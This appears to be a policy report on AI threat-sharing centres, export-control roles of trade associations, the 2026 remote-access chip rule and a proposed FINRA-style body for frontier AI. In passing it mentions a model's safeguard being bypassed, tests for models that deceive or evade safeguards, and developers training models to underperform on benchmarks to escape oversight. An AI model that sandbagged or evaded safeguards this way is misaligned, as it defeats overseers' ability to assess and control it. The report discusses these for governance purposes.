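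A sector can set up such a centre fairly late. The Space ISAC dates from 2019. Its chair, Visner (2026), told a House subcommittee that it was the sector's principal platform for sharing information, though he was describing his own organisation. Centres can also depend too much on one supporter. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, which have had to take on more of their own cyber defence since federal support changed. Its parent organisation is now running a pilot in which these governments use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The help may be useful, but it could put the centre in an awkward position if it had to warn its members about an OpenAI model.

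An AI centre could copy an ISAC's procedures more easily than the kind of information it shares. Much of what an ISAC sends out is simple, such as an internet address for members to block. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when an AI agent misuses access it shouldn't have had, "there's no patch to issue". Other developers need a description of what the agent did and a test they can run on their own models.

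The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC to share warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI) and the National Cyber Director, according to MeriTalk. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that it would be the first ISAC without a specific sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that he had no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get the centre right so that industry wouldn't feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". Nobody seems to have announced a launch by early December 2026.

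Several parallel groups already exist or are on the way:

| Body | Who runs it | What it handles | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Association of six developers | Flaws in models, threats to them, dangerous capabilities | In use since 2025 |
| Sector ISACs | Usually non-profits serving one sector | Cyber threats to that sector | In use |
| AI-ISAC | Homeland Security | AI security threats to infrastructure | Proposed, no known launch |
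| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | Software flaws that AI has found | Launched July 2026 |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Alliance of over 120 organisations, including Nvidia | AI security incidents and near misses | Draft published August 2026 |

Gold Eagle comes from a June 2026 executive order, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes its job as checking reports of software flaws, removing duplicates and speeding up repairs. It deals with flaws that AI finds in other people's software, so it isn't an obvious place to report distillation. SAFE would publish lessons from confidential reports, and its draft says no single vendor should control the findings. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for another body, an AI threat fusion centre. Companies may soon have trouble working out which body to report to.

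### Legal protection for companies that share

The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials, CISA, as the agency. It shields companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures under its rules. Riley explains in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the law covers sharing between companies as well as with the federal government. A company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. When it shares with the government, it generally has to use Homeland Security's system to be protected, so an informal call to another agency may not be covered. The Act also includes an antitrust exemption.

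As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until 11 December. Congress let it lapse during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep that provision (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The Senate hasn't passed its version. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Counsel should check whether the law is still in force before relying on it after 11 December.

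If the Act lapses, companies can still share threat information, but their lawyers will probably want to review each report more carefully. The FMF's contract would still bind its members, but a private contract can't stop a customer from suing. Industry groups told House leaders that the administration considers Gold Eagle "fundamentally at risk" without the Act.

Even when it is in force, the Act may not cover every report of distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use. Using stolen passwords or attacking a model's safeguards would probably count as a threat. It is much less certain that the definition covers a customer who pays for an account under a real name and then trains a rival model on the answers. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but a clear statement on distillation would help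 companies more.

### One report from detection to publication

Suppose a developer notices 2,000 accounts, all opened within ten days, that send its model similar maths problems around the clock and ask it to show its reasoning. It must first decide whether to block them or keep watching. If it blocks them at once, the people behind them learn they have been caught and open new accounts elsewhere. If it watches for a month, they may collect most of what they wanted. The accounts could also be legitimate, since a university testing many models or a reseller with many small customers can produce similar traffic. Secretly giving worse answers, as the agencies advise, would then harm an innocent customer.

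The developer then decides what to send the FMF. Other members need details such as payment patterns, internet addresses and the typical form of the prompts to find the same operation in their own records. They don't need customers' names or full conversations, and sending those could break privacy law and tell competitors who the customers are. But if the developer removes too much, other members can't match the report to their own records. A sensible compromise is to tell the association's staff which company made the report, so that they can ask it questions, but not to tell other members.

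The association should send the report to the security teams at the other five companies, not to anyone who sets prices or sells subscriptions. Suppose two of those companies find the same prompt patterns, and all three companies' records together show a single operation. The association can tell all the members about the pattern, but each should check its own evidence and decide for itself whether to close accounts. If members agreed to cut off a customer together, an innocent customer could lose access to most of the leading American models because of one company's mistaken suspicion, and the agreement could raise antitrust problems.

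The members must also decide whether to tell the government, and whether to name the companies that were hit. An intelligence agency may be able to find out who is behind a proxy account, which a developer usually can't. It can also warn companies outside the FMF, such as xAI. If the members say nothing, officials may make decisions about chip exports without the best available evidence. But an agency might treat the members' guess about who is responsible as a finding and act against the wrong company. A report to the government should therefore separate what the members observed from what they infer. It should also state whether the agency may share the report or use it for anything besides defence, although these terms can't override the agency's legal duties.

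The last decision is whether to tell the public. A detailed announcement in the first week would show the distiller which signals exposed it, and if the announcement named the wrong company, a correction would not undo the damage. Waiting too long leaves aggregators and small developers unprotected, and the public is asked to accept policies based on evidence it has never seen. The members could first warn likely victims privately, then publish a summary a few months later, once the technical details are less useful to an attacker. The accusation should come from a developer or agency prepared to defend it in public.

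### What outsiders can learn

An outsider can find out which companies take part in the FMF's system, what kinds of information it covers and what recipients may do with it. Nobody outside can tell how many reports members send, how quickly the FMF passes them on or whether a recipient has ever ignored a serious warning. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the FMF could safely publish a few totals each year:

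- the number of reports in each of the three categories
- how many members sent at least one report
- the median time between receiving a report and passing it on
- how many reports led a recipient to fix something
- how many suspected attacks turned out to be innocent
- how many reports the FMF or its members passed to a government, and how many requests they received from one.

Because the FMF has only six members, small numbers can reveal which company they refer to. If the FMF reported a single dangerous capability in a year when only one member had released a major model, readers could guess which company's model had it. The FMF could avoid this by publishing "fewer than five" instead of an exact low number and by waiting six months after the year ends. Individual companies' figures and the thresholds that trigger an investigation should stay private, although an independent auditor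 could see both and confirm the totals.

A rise in the total number of reports might mean more attacks, better detection or more trust among members. The number of fixes is a better guide to whether the system works, and the number of members reporting would at least show whether some receive reports without submitting any.

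## Using associations to apply export and trade controls

A company may decide for itself whether to warn its rivals about an attack, but it has no such choice about export controls. If it ships a controlled chip without a licence, it breaks the law, even if its trade association had said the chip was fine. Officials and companies therefore need to know which parts of a control an association can safely take on. There are six main tasks:

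| Task | What an association can do | What needs public power |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the control list | Supply engineers who know which products a threshold would catch and who else sells them | Choosing the threshold and making it law |
| Classifying goods | Write worksheets, train staff, advise on hard cases | Giving a ruling that binds customs and prosecutors |
| Screening customers | Run a shared database, standardise the questions | Banning sales to a named buyer, using secret intelligence |
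| Licensing | Explain the forms, collect complaints about delays | Granting or refusing a licence, setting conditions |
| Checking after shipment | Arrange audits that buyers have accepted by contract | Demanding records, entering premises |
| Punishing breaches | Suspend or expel a member | Fines, prison, bans on exporting |

Associations are best suited to classifying items and screening buyers, because otherwise hundreds of companies would each look up the same rule and the same buyer. They are least suited to licensing, because an association that could refuse licences could keep a member's competitor out of a market.

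### Japan: CISTEC

Japan's Center for Information on Security Trade Controls (CISTEC) grew out of a scandal involving Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine shipped the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers. CoCom, the Western allies' export control forum, restricted such machines, so Toshiba Machine described them to Japan's trade ministry as a simpler model, and the ministry believed it. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale told CoCom in December 1985, but the ministry accepted Toshiba Machine's denial and did little more until the US government pressed it in 1987.

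American officials said the machines had helped Soviet submarines run more quietly, although the submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president both resigned, and a 1988 US law banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five, and CISTEC opened in April 1989.

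CISTEC's worksheets would not have stopped Toshiba Machine, which knew what it was selling. They help with a more common problem, the honest exporter who can't tell whether a product is on the list. Classifying a machine tool goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer finds the entries on Japan's control list that might cover the machine.
2. It takes CISTEC's worksheet for those entries, which turns each legal threshold into a question, such as how many axes the machine can move at once or how precisely it can position a part.
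3. An engineer writes in the machine's own figures and marks whether they exceed the thresholds.
4. If they do, the exporter applies to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) for a licence. If they don't, the manufacturer can give the completed sheet to the trading company that ships the machine.

A product below the thresholds may still need a licence if the buyer is likely to use it for weapons. METI publishes a list of foreign organisations that exporters should treat with extra care. CISTEC sells access to its own database, compiled from public sources, which exporters use alongside the ministry's list. A match doesn't prohibit the sale, but the exporter should then ask more questions, apply for a licence or decline the sale.

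CISTEC's income comes largely from members' dues and the sale of guides, courses, examinations and database access. This keeps the cost to taxpayers low, but it gives CISTEC a mild interest in complicated rules, because exporters are more likely to pay for guidance when the rules are hard to follow. Small exporters need this help most and are the least able to pay for it.

CISTEC's biggest limit is that it cannot decide what the law means. In March 2020 Tokyo police arrested three executives of the manufacturer Ohkawara Kakohki on suspicion of exporting spray dryers without a licence. Spray dryers turn liquids into powder, and Japan controls exports of those that could process germs for weapons and can be sterilised without being taken apart. The police and the company disagreed about what counted as sterilising. Prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021, but by then one of the three had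 died of cancer after courts refused him bail. In May 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the arrests and prosecution were unlawful. No association's worksheet could have protected the executives, because the police applied their own interpretation of the rule.

### Korea: a public agency

South Korea gives similar work to a public body, the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry, which has an official role under the Foreign Trade Act. A centre attached to the Korea International Trade Association began the work in the mid-2000s. A separate institute took over in 2007 and adopted the agency's current name in 2024.

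A Korean exporter can classify its own product or ask the agency for a determination. The agency decides on the government's behalf, so its answer is official, unlike CISTEC's advice. It also sees what exporters across the country ask about, which helps the ministry notice gaps in the list. But the government has to pay for engineers, and exporters have to wait for an answer.

For advanced chips, the Korean arrangement is safer when a wrong answer could send an exporter to prison. If the rule is clear and the volume is large, the Japanese one is cheaper. A country could combine them by letting an association handle routine products and having only a public office issue binding rulings.

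### CSIA's notice on where a chip comes from

Associations can do similar technical work for tariffs. On 11 April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA) sent its members an "urgent notice" on how to declare a chip's country of origin. An American company may design a chip, then have it made in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia, and importers had not always agreed on which country to declare.

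In the notice, CSIA cited a customs principle under which a product's origin is the place where its four-digit tariff heading changes. Blank silicon wafers fall under heading 3818 and integrated circuits, packaged or not, fall under 8542, so the heading changes in the factory that puts the circuits on the wafer and does not change again during packaging. CSIA advised importers to declare that factory's location as the origin and to keep purchase documents ready for customs to inspect.

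China's extra duty on American goods was 84% on the day of the notice and 125% from the next day. The ordinary duty on integrated circuits was zero. For a chip priced at $100 on arrival, the importer's bill from 12 April looked like this:

| | Made in the United States | Made in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Extra duty (125%) | $125.00 | $0.00 |
| Value-added tax (13% of price plus duty) | $29.25 | $13.00 |
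| Total | $254.25 | $113.00 |

Most businesses can reclaim the value-added tax, so the real difference was the $125 duty, which depended entirely on where the chip was made. Nvidia and Qualcomm are American companies, but they have most of their chips made in Taiwan, and those chips were exempt. Chips from Texas Instruments' American factories were subject to the full duty. Chinese buyers could therefore keep importing the processors they had trouble replacing, while CSIA's members, many of which make simpler chips that compete with Texas Instruments', gained protection.

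The notice mattered less within weeks. By late April, importers were reporting that customs had waived the duty on several kinds of American chip. On 14 May, after talks in Geneva, China cut the extra duty to 10%, which lowered the duty on the same $100 chip from $125 to $10.

CSIA was implementing policy when it explained a customs rule and told importers how to follow it, but customs kept the power to accept or reject each declaration. It isn't publicly known whether customs officials asked for the notice or saw a draft. If customs had disagreed with the notice, an importer that relied on it would have had no claim against CSIA, and at a rate of 125% a mistake could cost more than the goods were worth.

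### The Jiangsu petition

On 13 September 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips. Dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, usually the price in the exporter's home market. If a chip sells for $2 in the United States and $1 in China, the dumping margin is the $1 difference divided by the $1 export price, or 100%. The importing country may charge a duty of up to that margin if the dumping has harmed its own producers.

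According to the ministry's announcement, the Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association, a provincial body, filed the petition on 23 July on behalf of the domestic industry. The case covers two kinds of chip made with older processes, of 40 nanometres or more: interface chips, which pass signals between parts of a device, and gate drivers, which switch power transistors on and off. The association claimed that imports of these chips from the United States rose 37% between 2022 and 2024 while their price fell 52%, according to the ministry's summary of the petition. The investigation was supposed to test these figures.

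An association is useful in such a case because Chinese law, like the World Trade Organization's rules, requires a petition to have enough support from the domestic industry. The companies that support it must account for more than half of the combined output of the companies that support or oppose it, and at least a quarter of all domestic output. Few companies could meet that test alone. A company that buys from Texas Instruments may also prefer not to file the petition in its own name.

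By the test for spotting state direction, the petition looks like ordinary lobbying. Jiangsu is home to several makers of analogue chips, and a duty on American competitors would help them, so members probably wanted the case for their own reasons. The timing of the investigation looks more like state direction, and the ministry probably chose when to use the case. It had held the petition for over seven weeks, then acted the day after Washington added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List and the day before trade talks in Madrid.

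In November 2025 the White House said that China had agreed to end this and its other investigations of American chip companies. An affected company should check the ministry's announcements for the case's current status instead of relying on the American account.

### How BIS reaches companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no counterpart to CISTEC. It mostly deals with each exporter separately, in several ways:

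- **Licences.** BIS can attach conditions to a sale. When it began to consider exports of certain AI chips to China case by case, it required exporters to make the recipients screen their own customers, partly to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).
- **Letters.** BIS can tell one company that a product now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. In April 2025 it did this to Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.
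- **Requests for records.** In May 2025 BIS's parent department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police, according to the official statement in Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.
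- **Advisory committees.** BIS appoints company engineers and lawyers to technical committees that advise on control thresholds and procedures. They hold some meetings in private so that members can discuss sensitive technology.

None of the first three would work well through an association. BIS could hardly ask a body run by Nvidia's competitors to pass on a letter about Nvidia's customers, and if 100 members were warned about a suspect, the suspect would probably find out before inspectors arrived. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) also has foreign members, which answer to their own governments. The advisory committees, whose members BIS chooses, give it much of the expertise that METI gets from CISTEC.

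American associations mainly comment on rules and explain them to members. They can comment only if BIS asks, and it often asks after a rule has taken effect. In January 2025 the National Foreign Trade Council (2025) published a letter in which associations complained to President Biden that BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, without first consulting industry. That April the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told BIS that the rule covered mainstream products, such as chips for gaming and farming, with "no nexus to national security". BIS announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. That decision can't be credited to the associations alone, because foreign governments had also protested and a new administration had taken office.

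Requests for practical help may do better than requests for fewer controls. Also in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) changed the rules for chip factories and packaging companies "in response to requests from the public" for clearer checks on customers. SIA still files broader objections. When it commented in October 2025 on another rule, which extended controls to affiliates of listed companies, its first recommendation was that BIS avoid controls that no other country had adopted (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025).

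### Consortia for exporting American AI

The US government also works through groups of companies to increase exports. An executive order of 23 July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program and required the Commerce Department to invite proposals from "industry-led consortia". Each consortium offers foreign countries a complete package of chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for specific uses such as health care or farming. Its proposal must name the target countries, explain who will build and run the data centres, and list the federal help the consortium wants. The department chooses among the proposals in consultation with other agencies, and the winners get priority for government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

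A consortium of this kind is closer to a joint sales team than to an association. Its members sell different parts of one product, so they compete with each other less than SIA's members do. The consortium may also disband after the project. The tax rules for business leagues would make it hard for an ordinary association to fill this role.

The order requires every package to comply with export controls, so a chosen consortium still needs a licence for any chip that requires one. The Commerce Department promotes the packages while BIS, one of its own bureaus, enforces the controls on them, and these roles can conflict. Members may also have a reason not to report violations. The company running the data centre would be the first to notice a suspicious customer, but reporting that customer could cost every member money. The contract should specify who checks customers and who may cut one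 off.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented time on them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on this practice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or a parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

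The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a data centre crosses the threshold when it gives the covered companies access to a combined total of 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s. For comparison, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s.

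A chip seller now has to look past its customer to the customer's customers:

1. It obtains details of the data centre's own checks, including whether anyone in the covered countries owns or controls the data centre's customers.
2. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know about a forbidden use unless it can resolve the doubt.
3. If the data centre is over the threshold, the seller applies for a licence, which BIS considers case by case.
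4. If the sale goes ahead without a licence, the seller must tell the data centre that it will need BIS's permission before it later goes over the threshold.

Companies don't need a licence to use the chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but they have to file with BIS first. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

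The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter sends a monthly report of the parties, products, quantities and destinations, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, and that chip designers from countries such as Israel face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

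BIS's legal position is open to challenge. It says a 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that a company renting out computing capacity wasn't exporting anything. BIS had also backed a bill to give it power over remote access. A company that followed BIS's published advice, or an association's summary of it, could now face an investigation for doing so.

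### How the associations responded

As of early December 2026, none of the main American technology associations seems to have published a detailed position on the rule. They have until 19 January 2027 to file comments, and associations often wait for the deadline because members need time to agree on a text. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to consider raising concerns directly or through trade associations, and highlights the threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres as subjects for comment.

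In September 2025 the technology association ITI (2025) warned that bills to track chips, restrict their export and limit access to American cloud services could slow the spread of American AI abroad. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, has told BIS that requirements for cloud providers could duplicate existing ones and weaken American providers' position abroad. Given these positions, both will probably ask for a higher threshold or simpler checks. American cloud companies may object less to the five-country licence, since they are exempt from it and many of their local competitors are not.

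According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. An association that prepared by talking only to BIS may therefore have missed the officials who wrote it. Comments on the rule will also come too late to help many data centres, which need a licence by mid-February whether or not BIS later changes the rule.

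In China the objections came from the government, whereas in December 2024 four associations had issued warnings. A foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures". Global Times (2026) reported that the commerce ministry objected on 17 November that the rule disrupted normal trade. The article quoted industry analysts but no association.

### What cloud providers could check together

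Much of the work the rule demands is repetitive, so an association could save its members a lot of it. If a company registered in Singapore asks ten data centres for capacity, all ten must find out who owns the company. With a shared register, an investigator could trace the ownership once and update the file when it changes. Banks already share files on each other through a registry run by Swift, the payments messaging network. An association could also write a standard form for data centres to send to chip sellers, and a common method for calculating TPP across linked sites. CISTEC's worksheets serve a similar purpose for machine tools.

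A shared register could also reveal customers that split their orders among several providers. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 600 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres that have no other covered customers. Each provides about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but no single provider can see that the developer has 47.5 million in total, almost four times the threshold. The arrangement may well be legal under the current rule, so the providers would have no clear duty to stop it, but BIS would want to know about it. An association could report the total without naming the providers.

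A register can't show what a customer does with the chips, or whether a Singapore company with Singapore owners is secretly working for someone in Shenzhen. Finding that out may take bank records, intelligence or a search warrant. The association's approval of a customer also wouldn't bind BIS, so a data centre that relied on the register and misjudged a customer would still have to explain its decision to the agency.

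Data centres have the most obvious conflict of interest, because they earn money from the customers they are supposed to check. Chip sellers have a similar conflict. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. If "business" means chips, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still met Nvidia's requirement. That is more than six times what the rule now allows without a licence.

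Large American cloud companies have the opposite temptation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with data centres in Malaysia and Singapore for customers, and with Chinese developers in AI models. If they dominated the association, they could design checks that a company with a large compliance department could easily afford but that would ruin a small local one. They could also use the register to see who was renting from whom. Companies with business in China also have reason to hesitate to help run the association, because Beijing might retaliate against them.

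Separate staff could run the register, for a flat fee that doesn't depend on how many customers pass. Members would see only the result for a customer that had applied to them, and foreign data centres would have seats on the board. BIS should also test the register, for example by having investigators pose as a new company with hidden Chinese ownership and try to rent 800 H100s. A similar test exposed the weak screening at the DNA suppliers.

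## Setting up a self-regulatory body for frontier AI developers

Cloud providers might join a shared customer register because it saves them work, but AI developers have no such reason to obey a body that can delay their next model. That body would need real power over its members, like FINRA's over American brokers or the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) over the companies that run the electricity grid. The planners of an AI equivalent have based it on FINRA.

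### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation with more than 4,000 employees. It oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms, which pay for it through fees. The process works like this:

1. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered securities association. FINRA is the only one for general brokers, so a firm can't look for a gentler regulator.
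2. FINRA drafts a rule and sends it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some routine changes, such as new fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them.
3. FINRA inspects every firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest every year. It can demand documents and testimony, and it can bar anyone who refuses from the industry.
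4. Most firms that FINRA accuses of a violation settle. A firm that contests the charge gets a hearing, usually before a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry.
5. The panel can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. It can also bar individuals from working for any member.
6. The firm can appeal to a FINRA committee, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

Most of FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership. If membership were optional, a firm facing a heavy fine could resign and carry on trading. As it is, a firm that resigns has to give up most of its business, and FINRA can still bring charges against it for up to two years after it leaves over what it did as a member.

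The SEC can also inspect FINRA, change its rules and bring its own cases against brokers. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case.

### How NERC's standards became binding

Electricity companies founded NERC in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the north-eastern United States. For decades, its reliability standards were voluntary. In August 2003, another blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that an Ohio utility, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow too close to its power lines and had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine it.

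In 2005 Congress allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to put a private body in charge of reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC. The first binding standards took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout. They apply to every company that owns or operates part of the high-voltage grid, whether or not it belongs to NERC.

Industry teams draft the standards, companies vote on them, and NERC's board adopts them. FERC then approves each standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem but can't write one itself. NERC and six regional bodies audit the companies and propose penalties, which FERC may review. A company can appeal to FERC and then to a court.

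FERC adjusted the maximum penalty to $1,584,648 per violation per day in January 2025. It normally raises the figure for inflation every January, so there may be a newer one.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Amazon researchers had found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure to follow.

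On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested a standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would voluntarily give the body their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. It would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. In a serious situation, the body might also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

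Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year and had in mind a board with a majority of independent members, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In his own essay, however, he asks only for a board that "includes" independent experts and open-source representatives.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all welcomed the proposal. The administration was working on a similar plan. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC and give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks cared because Bessent and others feared cyberattacks carried out with AI.

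In August the White House circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft had reportedly stalled by 28 August, as Hess (2026) also noted in *US still pinning down AI approach*. A week later the administration was still weighing two models for a regulator, both run by industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

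*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk spoke to President Trump and stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. In July Musk had called Hassabis's framework "a good starting point for discussions". An official counting supporters should therefore ask each company what it thinks of a specific draft, because praising the general idea commits a company to very little.

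The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. The Chinese journalist 李 gives this account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting. If so, the companies had less reason to agree on anything strict. Streeck and Schmitter's theory predicts that companies accept discipline to avoid something worse from the state, and the White House had just shelved its own draft. However, the June export controls showed that it could still act suddenly, and the companies had good reason to want a calmer procedure.

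Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a safety standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the plan's tentative name, SAFA, on 24 September. The companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That is a big departure from FINRA, whose rules need the SEC's approval.

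As of early December 2026, SAFA still seems to be only a plan. At least one news aggregator has reported a formal launch, but the better sources don't support this. The Information relied on people familiar with the matter, and Stan wrote that The Next Web had not verified the story and that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. No charter, membership list or rulebook appears to be public. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the signatories of its Accord, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* described no role for SAFA. Incorporation papers or an announcement from one of the three companies would be good evidence that SAFA exists.

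### Who has to join, and what counts as a frontier model

A voluntary body can start quickly because it doesn't need a statute. It can also change its tests without asking Congress, which matters when a test may be out of date within months. Hassabis told Axios that developers would want the "frontier" label because of its prestige. The label might attract a small company trying to get noticed, but Meta and xAI are already well known and would gain little from it.

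The main objection is that a company outside the body could use the 30-day review to win customers from the members. TechCentral reported that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because countries faced consequences for not complying. He said a voluntary scheme produces "only a suggestion, not a standard".

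Hassabis proposes making the tests compulsory later, as a condition of selling in the United States. This would cover any foreign company with American customers. It would have much less effect on a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights, since Americans could download them from a server abroad. His proposal covers frontier models from every country but includes no method for making DeepSeek or Zhipu submit theirs.

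Until there is a law, the administration could use the White House Accord to give SAFA influence. The accord's signatories already have to hire outside auditors, and the government's task force could ask them to use ones that meet SAFA's standards. Meta, xAI and Nvidia would then have to address those standards without joining SAFA. They might refuse the request, because their chief executives opposed the earlier plan, but they would at least have to explain why their own auditors were good enough.

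The body also needs a way to decide which models it covers. Hassabis would use scores on benchmarks that the body would choose and regularly update. Benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, which are what make it dangerous. But a model can be scored only after most of its training is done, and a developer near the threshold could submit a weaker version or train the model to do badly on the relevant questions.

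California's law instead sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so its duties can begin early. But a computing threshold misses models that become highly capable with less computing, for example through distillation. A body could use both measures, covering any model that exceeds the computing threshold or scores high enough on the benchmarks.

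According to 李, SAFA itself would set these standards. The founders could then write definitions that cover a rival's main product but exempt their own smaller models. FINRA would have to submit such a rule to the SEC. SAFA could get part of the same protection by publishing each draft definition, inviting comments from non-member companies and leaving the decision to directors who don't work for a developer.

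### The board and the money

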